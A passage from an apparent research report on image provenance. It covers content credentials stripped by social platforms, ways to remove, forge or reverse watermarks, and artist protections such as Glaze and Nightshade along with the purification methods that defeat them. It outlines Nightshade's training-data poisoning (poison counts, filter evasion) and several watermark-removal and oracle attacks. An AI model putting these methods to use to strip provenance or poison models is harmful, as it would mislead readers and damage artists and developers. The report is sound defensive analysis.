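| Genuine photographs without a credential | 700 | 700 |
| Fakes without a credential | 997 | 970 |
| Chance that a photograph without a credential is genuine | 700 of 1,697, or 41% | 700 of 1,670, or 42% |

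The tenfold increase in forgery reduces the reader's confidence in a signed picture from 99% to 91%, so the chance of being wrong rises from about one in a hundred to one in eleven. An editor choosing an illustration might accept that risk, but a court should not convict anyone on such evidence.

The chance that a signed picture is genuine also depends on how likely it was to be genuine before the credential was checked. Suppose the picture shows something surprising, and experience suggests that only one in ten such pictures is genuine. A valid credential raises the chance to 92% when forging is hard, but only to 53% when it is easier, which is little more than a reason to investigate the picture.

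Averages over all fakes also overstate how reliable the signature is in the cases that matter most. Most fakes are jokes, advertisements or decoration, and their makers have no reason to forge a credential. Somebody who fakes evidence for a trial has a strong reason. If 30% of the fakes in some category carried valid credentials, and 30% of the genuine photographs did too, a credential would be no evidence that a picture in that category was genuine. A checker therefore needs to know how often valid credentials appear on fakes whose makers have a strong reason to forge them, and nobody has measured that rate.

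Forgery hardly changes the result for pictures without credentials. In both columns, a missing credential lowers the chance that a picture is genuine only from 50% to a little over 40%, because most genuine photographs are unsigned too. A reader who rejected every unsigned picture in this example would reject 700 genuine photographs, more than twice the number of signed ones.

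## Missing credentials and removable watermarks

A signed photograph can lose its credentials without anyone meaning to remove them. The manifest is stored in the same file as the picture, so any program that makes a new file from the picture can omit the manifest. A screenshot records only what is on the screen, which doesn't include the manifest. A program that shrinks or recompresses a photograph drops the manifest unless the program's developers have added support for Content Credentials. Some social media sites process uploads this way.

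### Uploads to social media

In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that its credentials identified it as AI-made, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. The owners of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn all sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

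A platform can also read the credentials, label the post and then discard them, so labelling has to be tested separately. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025 and found correct labels on 169 (33%). The best platform, Pinterest, labelled 55%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

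Some of these failures occurred because platforms could not read every label format. OpenAI and Google put the AI label inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta puts it in an older kind of metadata from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not IPTC metadata, while Instagram seemed to read IPTC metadata but not C2PA manifests. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google used. LinkedIn therefore missed everything from Meta, and Pinterest missed everything from Google. If Indicator took about a third of its material from each company, this alone explains why both platforms scored 67%.

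Neither the Post nor Indicator tested photographs signed by a camera. The platforms have mostly promised to label AI content, and a site that reads credentials only to find AI content has little reason to display a camera's record.

Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Hany Farid thought that disclosure was "not the highest priority" for them. Incentives probably explain much of this. A platform pays to store and display credentials, while most of the benefit goes to readers, photographers and news organisations. A label may also make a post less popular or annoy the person who uploaded it. Google told the Post that adoption takes time. TikTok moved up to C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), but the Post's test suggests that membership does not reliably predict what a platform does with uploads. Platforms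 will have a stronger incentive from January 2027, when California starts to require large ones to keep such data.

### When a credential is missing

If a signature can be removed, nobody can tell a file that lost its signature from a file that never had one. Gleichauf and Geer (2024) make this point about documents in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, and it applies equally to photographs. A missing credential becomes weaker evidence that a picture is fake as platforms remove more credentials. In the earlier example of 2,000 photographs, a missing credential lowered the chance that a picture was genuine from 50% to 41%. If platforms stripped half of all credentials, it would lower the chance only to 46%.

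Readers may take a missing credential as a sign that an image is fake. Young and colleagues worry about people who film human rights abuses without provenance tools, often with poor or interrupted internet access. A government that wants to deny such footage can point out that it is unsigned. They cite an account of protests in Iran in which the mere suspicion of AI manipulation helped those with the most to hide. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labelling at Britain's Open University, told the Post that the danger is a world in which people mistrust every picture until someone proves it real.

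Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools may eventually need to say when they cannot establish a picture's provenance, instead of showing nothing. Until credentials are common, most files would get that message. The wording matters because readers could easily take "no provenance found" as a warning.

### A watermark that leads to the manifest

Watermarks can help recover lost credentials. The company that signs the picture keeps a copy of the manifest in an online database, called a manifest store, and hides an identification number in the pixels. If a platform strips the manifest, checking software reads the hidden number and fetches the stored copy. AFP's system for its election photographs worked similarly.

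The software then hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the recovered manifest. If the platform removed the manifest but left the rest of the file alone, the two match, because the hash never covered the manifest. The reader can then rely on the record as if it had stayed attached. If the platform also recompressed the picture, the hashes differ. The software can still identify the record the picture probably came from, but it can't determine whether somebody has also altered the scene.

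Young and colleagues reserve the term "high-confidence" for pictures whose hash matches a valid manifest, whether the manifest is still attached or was found through the watermark. They listed 60 combinations of results from checking the manifest, the watermark and a fingerprint (a rough summary of a picture's appearance that can find similar pictures in a database), and 20 met this standard. They advise that tools for the public show only these results and leave weaker matches to forensic investigators. This protects readers from false certainty, but it also limits how often a watermark can restore missing credentials, because recompression changes the hash and is one of the most common things that happens to an uploaded picture. A newspaper could still show the stored original beside the altered copy and let readers compare them.

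For the high-confidence label, Young and colleagues assume that a well-protected online service made and signed the picture, which describes an AI generator better than a camera. A recovered manifest is also reliable only if software checks it properly, and Golaszewski and colleagues found an approved program that accepted a revoked certificate.

Watermarks can survive much ordinary damage. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) hid 256 bits in each of 500 images with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta, then compressed the images, cropped them or simulated a screenshot shared on social media. Their detector recovered at least 90% of the bits from every image. An unmarked image would match about half the bits by chance, and the odds of it reaching their 75% detection threshold are far below one in a trillion.

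However, finding a mark is easier than reading an address from it. If 90% of the bits are correct, about 25 of the 256 are wrong. The designer must either use some of the bits to correct errors or search the store for the nearest number. Space for error correction is limited because, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes, no watermark can maximize picture quality, data capacity and durability at once.

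### The music industry's challenge

The record companies faced this trade-off in 2000. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of more than 200 music and technology companies, planned to watermark songs and have approved players refuse marked songs they were not authorised to play. In September it invited the public to defeat six of its technologies, including four watermarks. For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark and a second song only with it. They had about three weeks to produce a version of the second song that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. An automatic checker judged the entries.

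Craver, McGregor and colleagues, mostly from Princeton and Rice universities, reported in *Reading Between the Lines* that they had defeated all four watermarks according to SDMI's own checker. SDMI objected that the checker did not measure whether the music had lost quality. The team's entries for one watermark also passed SDMI's later listening test with experts, known as "golden ears". The firmest result is therefore the removal of one watermark with no loss that the experts could hear. The quality of the entries for the other three remained in dispute.

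The contest was harder than real piracy in some respects. Craver and colleagues note that SDMI gave contestants less information than a pirate would have had, and a pirate would have had no deadline. Like the designers of CSS, SDMI's members relied partly on secrecy. The team worked out much of one design from the music alone, then found what appeared to be a description of it in a published US patent. They had given up a share of the prize to keep the right to publish, but SDMI and the record industry then used legal threats to try to stop them from publishing.

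SDMI became inactive in May 2001. Its former director, Leonardo Chiariglione, later wrote that none of the technologies had met the requirements, one of which was that expert listeners should not notice the marks. So the watermarks had failed on sound quality as well as durability, which are hard to achieve together because making a mark stronger usually makes it easier to notice.

### Watermarks in the Sand

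*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, argues on theoretical grounds that no watermark on AI output can be "strong", meaning impossible to remove without spoiling the work. The argument does not depend on any particular watermarking method.

The argument starts from the need to avoid false alarms. A useful detector must ignore nearly all good pictures or texts that carry no mark, so most good answers to any request must count as unmarked. Suppose an attacker could move step by step from a marked answer to other good answers, until the result was close to a random pick from all the good answers. That result would almost certainly count as unmarked. If the detector wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 1,000, it would flag the attacker's final picture only about one time in 1,000.

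Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand* describes a watermark-removal attack that requires a way to judge whether an altered output is still a good answer to the original request, and a way to make random changes that, repeated many times, can reach the whole range of good answers. The researchers' implementation removed several recent watermarks from AI-written text, though they say it was not the most efficient attack.

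The first assumption, that the attacker can judge quality, seems mild because a person or a capable AI model can do this, and better models should make it easier to satisfy. The second is harder to satisfy because the steps must not leave the attacker stuck near the starting point. The theorem also puts no useful limit on how long removal takes, so a watermark could still make it slow and expensive.

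The argument is weaker for photographs of real events. Someone who asked an AI for a picture of a flooded street will accept any convincing one, but a thief who wants to strip AFP's watermark from a particular photograph needs the same street, people and water level. A long series of random changes would produce a different picture. This method of removing the watermark is therefore less useful, though the theorem doesn't show that the watermark is safe.

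### Removal in practice

Attackers have removed watermarks in practice without relying on the theorem. A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading AI conference, asked entrants to remove invisible watermarks from images. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry as evidence of near-perfect removal with minimal loss of image quality, and a separate study found much the same for watermarks in recorded speech. Nemecek and colleagues report that the winning system worked on a variety of marks. These results agree with the removal tests on four research watermarks described earlier. None of these tests covered the marks that companies such as Google now use on billions of pictures, but Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to remove even the best invisible marks.

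People can remove a watermark by accident. AI editing tools often redraw a picture instead of adjusting its existing pixels, and a 2025 study cited by Young and colleagues found that this can destroy watermarks designed to survive ordinary distortion. Someone who asks a program to brighten the sky might erase a news agency's watermark without knowing it was there. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends testing any hidden mark against AI editing. The watermarks in Nemecek and colleagues' 500 images survived compression and cropping, but those tests did not include AI editing.

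Visible marks are weaker. Sora and Google's rival Veo both put one on their videos, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Services that erase Sora's logo appeared online within weeks of the app's release. The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials.

### Copied marks

Forgery differs from removal because the attacker has to add a mark that the detector will accept. Researchers described a way to copy a watermark from one work to another as early as January 2000. After such copying, the detector finds a valid number that belongs to a different picture. Young and colleagues consider this difficult but possible, especially with the help of AI.

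Linking the watermark to a manifest is a good defence against this. The copied number leads to a record of the other picture, whose hash won't match and whose thumbnail, if the store keeps one, shows a different scene. In their comparison of methods, Young and colleagues say that combining a manifest with a watermark resists forgery and stripping by platforms, but not deliberate removal. If an attacker erases both, the software has nothing to look up.

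Another approach is to make the mark unforgeable. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models* (2026), which concerns AI-written text, introduces a "robust" signature that still verifies after small changes to the text, whereas an ordinary signature fails if a single character changes. Nobody without the key can make a robust signature verify on a text that differs greatly from everything the signer has signed. But a small change can reverse a text's meaning, for example by deleting the word "not". Young and colleagues raise the same problem with fingerprints of pictures.

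Gleichauf and Geer point out that a leaked secret watermarking method undermines every mark an organisation has ever issued, whereas a leaked key in a certificate system affects only its owner and whoever depends on that owner. Nikon faced a similar problem in 2011, when one extracted key made all its signed pictures doubtful. Young and colleagues advise watermark operators to have a replacement method ready, which would protect new pictures but not old ones.

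### Public detectors

A watermark informs the public only if the public can check for it. When the Post ran its test, OpenAI used its detector only internally and Google's SynthID detector was not open to the public. Laws in California and the EU have since pushed companies to publish detectors, and EBU Spotlight lists Meta and TikTok among those that introduced them in 2026. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that make AI-generated media. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and that only one of the others had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

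Publishing a detector also helps attackers, who can use it to test whether an altered picture still carries the mark. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. SDMI's online checker gave contestants the same kind of help. Gleichauf and Geer argue that an attacker who persists long enough will find a version that gets the desired answer.

Young and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards before a company opens its detector, such as putting several watermarks in each picture or using different keys for different pictures. For software that looks for signs of AI without relying on a watermark, they recommend limiting the number of queries, admitting only trusted partners and withholding the confidence score, which an attacker can use to tell whether each change is helping. The same precautions would make sense for watermark detectors, but a service limited to trusted partners is not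 much use to ordinary readers. AFP, with its browser plugin, and companies with public detectors both have to choose between openness and secrecy.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. The attack described earlier, in which somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, is more effective when the tool also adds an invisible watermark. A detector that checks only for the watermark correctly finds it, and readers conclude that the event never happened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024) had warned that propagandists might discredit pictures of real events in this way.

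Another reversal leaves the real photograph unchanged. The attacker has an AI generator produce a close imitation, which a detector correctly identifies as synthetic, and then presents that result as proof that the original was fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy answer, but the people most likely to need a signature often don't have one.

An attacker could also remove all marks from an AI image and use a stolen certificate to sign it as a photograph. A checking program with an up-to-date list of trusted signers should reject the image, but only once someone discovers the theft. The record of Nikon's revoked certificates also suggests that some programs won't check whether a certificate has been revoked.

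Attackers can also change a photograph's date to make a recent atrocity look old or an old disaster look new. Most photographs carry the time of capture in unsigned metadata, which anybody can edit. Young and colleagues recommend that cameras sign this metadata and that platforms explore ways to distinguish signed metadata from unsigned.

### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Companies often present credentials and watermarks as two layers of defence, but the usual software checks each one separately. Nemecek and colleagues gave 500 AI-generated, watermarked images valid manifests that described them only as edited by a person. The watermark survived in every image. They submitted one of the images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker, which displayed it as human-edited. The checker warned only that it did not recognise the organisation behind the certificate,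 because the team had made its own certificate.

The manifest could contradict the watermark because C2PA does not require signers to declare that AI made a picture, or signing software to look for an existing watermark. An honest manifest for the same image differed only in its description of how the picture began and which program had handled it. Nobody had to break the cryptography, and the same contradiction could arise by accident when an editor opens an unlabelled AI picture and exports it with credentials.

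Nemecek and colleagues then built a checker that reads both marks. It reports a contradiction when a valid manifest doesn't mention AI but the pixels carry an AI company's watermark. The checker correctly sorted all 3,500 test images. Of these, 2,000 had misleading credentials, and the team had also compressed, cropped or otherwise degraded three quarters of those.

That perfect score is weak evidence of how the joint checker would handle difficult cases. The team used one strong watermark, controlled both the marking and the checking, and started every test from an AI-generated image. They did not test a genuine signed photograph onto which somebody had copied an AI watermark. The checker would report the same contradiction for that photograph as for a disguised fake, so an investigator would know that one of the marks was misleading, but not which one. An attacker can also avoid the contradiction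 by removing the watermark, which leaves a false manifest with no watermark to contradict it. Nemecek and colleagues call that outcome arguably more dangerous.

A general joint checker would also need access to every company's detector. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) explains that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. Without cooperation between companies, a newspaper would have to query them one by one, and some don't yet have a detector.

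### People who leave the mark alone

Defenders of watermarks accept that a determined person can remove them but say most people won't try. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes watermarks as a minimal deterrent to sophisticated adversaries but still worth pursuing because they add friction for the average user. Srinivasan considers watermarks more accurate than other ways of identifying AI content and harder to erase or forge, though not foolproof. Bandara's research with Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labels do inform people that a picture is fake.

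The reply is sound for some purposes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose people post 10,000 AI pictures, of which 9,500 are jokes, illustrations and advertisements and 500 are meant to deceive. The mark survives on 95% of the harmless pictures, because their makers have no reason to remove it, and on 5% of the deceptive ones.

| | Harmless | Deceptive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pictures posted | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
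| Mark survives | 9,025 | 25 | 9,050 |
| No mark left | 475 | 475 | 950 |

The detector finds about 90% of all the AI pictures, which is useful to a platform that wants to label them or a researcher who wants to count them. But it finds only 25 of the 500 deceptive ones, so it is a poor tool for catching fraud. Deceptive pictures make up one in twenty of the AI pictures posted, but half of those without a mark. A reader who learns to expect a label on AI pictures will be more easily deceived by the 475 deceptive ones without one.

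The example optimistically assumes that every AI company marks its pictures and that platforms act on the marks that survive. Users of openly published models can switch the marking off, and some of those models never had it. If platforms labelled two thirds of the marked pictures, as the best performers in Indicator's audit did, readers would see about 6,000 labels instead of 9,050, and about 3,000 harmless pictures would go unlabelled although nobody had tried to hide anything.

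## Image perturbations meant to disrupt AI training

A protective perturbation, unlike a watermark, should work without anyone checking for it. That suits artists, who can't keep their work private because they have to show it to sell it. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 1,100 artists for *Glaze*, nearly all of whom posted work online. Just over half of those who posted online had already started posting less or taking work down because of AI, or expected to, and more than half of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers.

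### Cloaks, poisons and unlearnable images

Glaze, developed at the University of Chicago, adds to images what its developers call a style cloak. It targets people who fine-tune a model on ten or twenty pictures by one artist to imitate that artist. If most of the pictures are cloaked, the model learns to connect the artist's name with a different style, so its imitations come out wrong.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is a poison that targets the base model, which a company trains on images from all over the web. It corrupts what the model learns about one concept, so a model trained on enough poisoned pictures of dogs will draw a cat when asked for a dog. A cloak therefore protects the artist who applies it, while a poison mainly makes it risky for a company to collect images without permission. The University of Cambridge (2025) calls Glaze's approach passive and Nightshade's active.

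Other researchers have tried to make images useless for learning. The goal is for a model trained on these "unlearnable" images to perform badly on ordinary ones, whatever it learns from them. Much of this work concerns classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and face recognition in particular. In one test in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), a model recognised the protected people only 8% of the time, half the rate under an earlier method.

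### How a small change misleads a model

Most current image generators learn from the output of a feature extractor rather than directly from pixels. This component converts each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content and style. Two pictures that look the same to a person normally produce similar numbers, but software can search for tiny pixel changes that alter the numbers greatly.

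Suppose one of the numbers an extractor computes is the total brightness of 5,000 pixels minus the total brightness of 5,000 others. If software brightens every pixel in the first group by 2 and darkens every pixel in the second by 2, on a scale of 0 to 255, the number changes by 20,000, although hardly anybody would notice the difference in the image. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the number by about 200. The perturbation has a large effect because it matches the way this extractor combines pixels, so it may affect an extractor that combines them differently much less.

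Glaze starts by making a copy of the artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, with the same subject. It then looks for a perturbation that makes the original resemble the restyled copy in the extractor's numbers:

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the artwork, δ is the perturbation and T is the other style. Ω(x, T) is the restyled copy, Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. The limit p caps how visible the perturbation may be, as estimated by software that predicts how different two pictures look to a person. Because the restyled copy shows the same subject as the original, the search uses the small visible change that p allows to alter style.

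Nightshade uses nearly the same calculation, but its target is a picture of something else. For a picture of a dog, the target might be a cat drawn by an image generator. The poisoned picture still looks like a dog and its caption still mentions a dog, so a person checking the two together finds nothing wrong.

### The original tests of Glaze

Four professional artists each gave Shan and colleagues between 26 and 34 unpublished works, and the team added works by 195 historical painters from a public collection. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator, both with and without cloaks on the training images, and generated new pictures in the artist's style. For 13 of the artists, members of the survey group then compared four imitations with four originals and rated how well the protection had worked.

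Raters judged the protection successful in fewer than 5% of their ratings without Glaze's cloaks and more than 93% with them. The success rate was 92% when Shan and colleagues sent cloaked works to a commercial imitation service whose methods they didn't know, and 87% when only a quarter of an artist's training images were cloaked. They also tried several ways of defeating Glaze, and the rate never fell below 85%. However, raters counted a badly degraded imitation as a success for the artist, so some of those results reflect removal attempts that ruined the picture rather than cloaks that survived.

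At the strength used in the tests, 92% of the artists were willing to post the cloaked version on their own site, and about a third would have accepted a plainly visible cloak. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection."

Shan and colleagues released Glaze in March 2023. By June, people had downloaded it more than 740,000 times, and several groups had tried to get past it. Shan and colleagues tested the two most serious attempts and found that the cloaks still worked, but they warned that a future method might defeat Glaze and expose cloaked works that artists had already posted. They also acknowledged that Glaze does little for established artists whose uncloaked work people had already downloaded.

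### The original tests of Nightshade

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that only a small part of a model's training set concerns any one concept, so a poisoner has to outweigh only the images that share that concept. In a widely used set of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, and most other nouns are rarer. People had previously assumed that poisoning a model trained on billions of images would take millions of bad ones.

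"Nightshade: Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models" reports tests on one model trained from scratch on a million images and three published models, each updated with 100,000 new images. Each attack added poisoned images aimed at one of 121 objects and styles to the training data. An automated classifier and 185 human raters judged how often the trained model drew the wrong thing. The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned images and more than 84% of the time with 200. A cruder attack, which used images with plainly false captions, needed 500 to 1,000 images to do as well.

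Poisoning "dog" also spoiled images for "puppy" and "husky", so a company couldn't solve the problem by swapping one word for another in users' requests. When the team attacked 250 concepts at once with 100 images each, the model also produced poor images for requests unrelated to any of them.

These numbers are small because the poison had to compete with few clean images. In an update of 100,000 images, only about 100 captions would mention a dog, so 100 poisoned pictures would equal the number of clean ones. When Shan and colleagues added more clean images to the model they had trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion, to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. If the same ratio held for a model trained from scratch on 600 million images, about 600,000 of them with "dog" in the caption, a poisoner would need at least 12,000 pictures of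 dogs, which is far fewer than millions but more than one artist's portfolio would hold.

The researchers also tested ways a company could filter out the poisoned images. Two of their filters each caught 47% of the poisoned images while wrongly rejecting 10% of the clean ones. About 159 of 300 poisoned images got through, still more than enough for the attack to work. Automatically rewriting all the captions hardly helped, because the captioning software also described the poisoned dog images as dogs.

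### Independent tests of the cloaks

In 2023 other researchers published the first purification method designed to defeat style protections. Glaze's developers objected that the method had been evaluated by software instead of people, and that it worked poorly on living artists' work. Hönig, Rando and colleagues designed their 2024 study, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, to meet both objections.

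The researchers chose five historical and five living artists and protected 18 images by each with Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the protected images, either as they were or after one of four clean-up methods. The models generated images of ten subjects for each artist, and five raters compared each result with an imitation made from the same artist's unprotected work. Raters with no preference would choose the imitation made from protected work 50% of the time, and they would almost never choose it if the protection worked perfectly.

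Glaze performed worse than its developers had reported even when nobody tried to remove the cloak. Raters preferred the copies from Glazed images 30% of the time, whereas the original study implied a ceiling of about 10%. Artists cannot control which training program a copier uses, and Hönig and colleagues used an ordinary one instead of the one from Glaze's own tests. They compared the two programs with help from Glaze's developers and attributed the gap to small differences between the programs.

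With the most effective clean-up method, the median across artists rose above 40% for all three tools. Living artists fared no better than historical ones, at 43.5% and 42.2%. The methods combined ordinary image-processing techniques, most of which predate the protection tools, and the most effective one differed only slightly from a countermeasure that Glaze's developers had tested and dismissed. Trying all four methods and keeping the best picture each time gave better results than copying unprotected work, although that compares four attempts with one.

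The raters were paid online workers. Hönig and colleagues had wanted artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of tools they relied on. The few who looked at copies of their own style agreed that the methods for getting around the protection worked. Artists might notice faults that online workers miss, but most of an illustrator's customers are not artists. A result just above 40% is still below 50%, so a little of the protection seems to have survived, and ten artists are too few to show how much it varies among them.

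Hönig and colleagues told Glaze's developers about their findings before publishing. Glaze 2.1 now protects new images against the specific methods in the study, but the update can't protect images already posted with an earlier version.

### Detection and removal since 2025

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) exploited a different weakness, which is that perturbations from the same program resemble one another. Because artists must be able to download the program, anyone can get it and train software to recognize its perturbations. According to a University of Cambridge summary, LightShed identified images protected with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection effectively. The filters that Nightshade's developers tried had caught fewer than half. The LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who ask for it, which slows down copiers but doesn't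 stop a capable company from building its own version.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found this regularity in both Glaze and Nightshade, which produce structured changes that follow the content of the image instead of resembling random noise. They also found that applying one protection after another makes the result easier to detect, which an artist who runs both programs for extra protection may not expect.

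Purification has also become less specialised. LightShed has to be trained on examples of protected images, but *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove protections without such training. In one test, a general model outperformed a purpose-built attack. As these models improve for other reasons, purification improves without extra work by the copier.

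Protections are easier to remove when the copier uses a different kind of model from the one they were computed against. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied six protections meant to stop people from editing a picture with AI, a problem closely related to imitation, and ran 2,100 editing tasks with such a mismatch. Purification reduced the average squared difference between these edits and edits of the clean original by roughly half to three quarters. The method also restored much of the training value of unlearnable images.

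A perturbation that fails to mislead a classifier remains in the picture, but a generator that redraws the picture may erase the perturbation entirely. The copier then has a clean image that, like a decrypted film, works with any later program. Zhao and colleagues consider this the main lesson of their tests.

Some researchers have tried to design perturbations that survive cleaning. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder than disrupting fine-tuning. The models used for cleaning often lack the feature extractor, which is the part of an image generator most vulnerable to perturbations. Nobody trains them on the artist's pictures, so the perturbations can't corrupt their training. They also redraw only fine detail, not overall structure, which leaves the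 perturbation little to distort.

Yang and colleagues therefore aimed their perturbation at the cleaning model itself, so that cleaning would damage the picture's fine detail. In their tests it spoiled the imitations more than earlier protections did, with less visible change to the original. They present it as a diagnostic method that makes copying take more effort and imitations easier to recognise. They don't expect it to scramble a picture's content as earlier protections could when nobody cleaned the image first. Other groups are still improving the cloaks. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) reduces the computation they need by concentrating on the parts of a model that respond most to style.

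### Why protection varies from one artwork to another

Protection varies widely between artists, which average results don't show. Hönig and colleagues found that their methods for defeating cloaks worked least well on artists whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected work. In those cases, the poor imitations were due to the model's weakness rather than the cloak. Martin and colleagues explain that rough or busy pictures hide a perturbation well, while flat colours and smooth areas make it easier to separate from the art. A cartoonist who draws clean lines may therefore get less protection than a painter with heavy brushwork.

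In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six protection methods, at nine strengths each, on 300 artworks. How well the same protection worked varied between artworks by much more than chance in the training process could explain. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others, so switching tools may not help their owners much.

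To make their scores useful to artists, Kang and colleagues asked five people to mark the point at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or become too distorted to use. On the two style measures, a single protection setting of moderate visibility fell short of that point for about 18% of the artworks, and for nearly half of the quarter that were hardest to protect. Their tool, PATINA, runs a brief trial on each artwork, predicts how well every setting would protect it and picks the weakest one that should be enough. At the same average visibility, PATINA fell short for fewer than 4% of the artworks.

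Purification removed much of this protection. After the most effective method from Hönig and colleagues' study, only about half of the artworks met the protection threshold, even at the highest cloak strength. PATINA helped predict which ones would fall short. By one measure of style, 33% of the artworks it had flagged as likely to fail met the threshold, against 74% of the rest. These predictions can help artists decide what to post, and the results suggest that strong purification doesn't defeat every cloak. However, Kang and colleagues scored the images mainly with software, and they don't know whether the pattern holds for the newest generators, which have a different internal design.

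### Why the copier moves last

The most general objection to perturbations predates Glaze. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) raised it against Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that alter people's photographs so that face-recognition systems trained on them will fail. Somebody who posts an altered photograph can't change the copies that others have already collected, and a company that collected them may choose its training method years later. If any method available by then ignores the alteration, the company can apply it to every photograph in its archive, so the perturbation has to defeat all future methods.

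"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that alter photographs to hinder face recognition, on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. A company with access to the programs could train a system to recognize people despite the alterations, and could detect altered photographs almost perfectly. A company that knew nothing about the programs could wait for better models. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by March 2021 a new face-recognition model had made it ineffective. LowKey failed against a system built on a general image model that came out the same month as LowKey.

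Each new version of the Blu-ray keys protected new discs for a while. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a better perturbation, by contrast, doesn't restore any protection, because the company can ignore a person's new photographs and train on the old ones. They considered giving each user a secret, random variation of the perturbation so that a company couldn't learn the pattern from the public program, but nobody had worked out how to do this, and it wouldn't help against a company that waits.

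The argument about faces applies to art only as far as its premises hold there. One premise, that a published image is fixed, is almost entirely true. An artist can replace a picture on a portfolio site, and because public datasets such as LAION-5B contain links instead of images, anyone who later follows the link will get the new version. But earlier downloads and web archives keep the old one.

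Copiers can also choose their method after an image has been protected, but waiting doesn't help all of them. Someone who wants to sell imitations of a fashionable illustrator this month gains nothing from a method that appears in three years, while a company that builds a new model every year can keep its archive and try again each time.

The argument also requires that one later method be enough to defeat the protection. In face recognition, a weakened perturbation often has no effect because the system still identifies the person correctly. Glaze's developers argued that art is different, since a slight shift in style still shows in the finished picture and spoils it for a buyer. When they tested a version of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' attack on Glaze, the artists they surveyed still judged the protection successful for more than 88% of the results. This was a good reply in 2023, but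 the study by Hönig and colleagues weakened it a year later. Raters found imitations made from protected work almost as good as those from unprotected work, and ordinary buyers would probably accept them.

The premise that the protected thing stays the same fits art least well. A photograph taken at 20 can identify somebody at 30, but styles change more than faces do. In the Glaze survey, 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those worried less about the theft of an old style. Protection that fails after some years would therefore still have been worth having for about 40% of the artists surveyed. Established artists with a settled style, however, are in nearly the same position as people trying to hide their faces.

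The argument also doesn't account for how long cloaks and poisons each need to last. A cloak has to hold for as long as the style is worth copying, while a poison has to work only once, because a company that trains on it must then go back to an older version of its model or pay to train again. A filter that appears the following year doesn't recover that expense, but it does let the company use the same images safely next time.

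### The case for using them anyway

Glaze's developers never claimed that the cloaks would last. They described Glaze as a necessary first step that would give artists some protection while laws and regulations caught up. They also pointed out that artists keep producing new work. More than 40% of artists with an online portfolio expected it to grow by over a quarter within a year. If they cloaked all their new work from the start, at least a fifth of the portfolio would be cloaked by then. In the developers' tests, cloaking a quarter of the training images was enough to spoil most imitations. But a copier who knows which works are older can train only on those.

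Another defence is that most copiers are careless, and Hönig and colleagues' figures give it some support. When they fed Glaze-protected pictures into a standard program without trying to remove the cloak, raters preferred the imitation made from unprotected work 70% of the time. None of these studies counted how many people give up after a poor result or look for another artist to copy.

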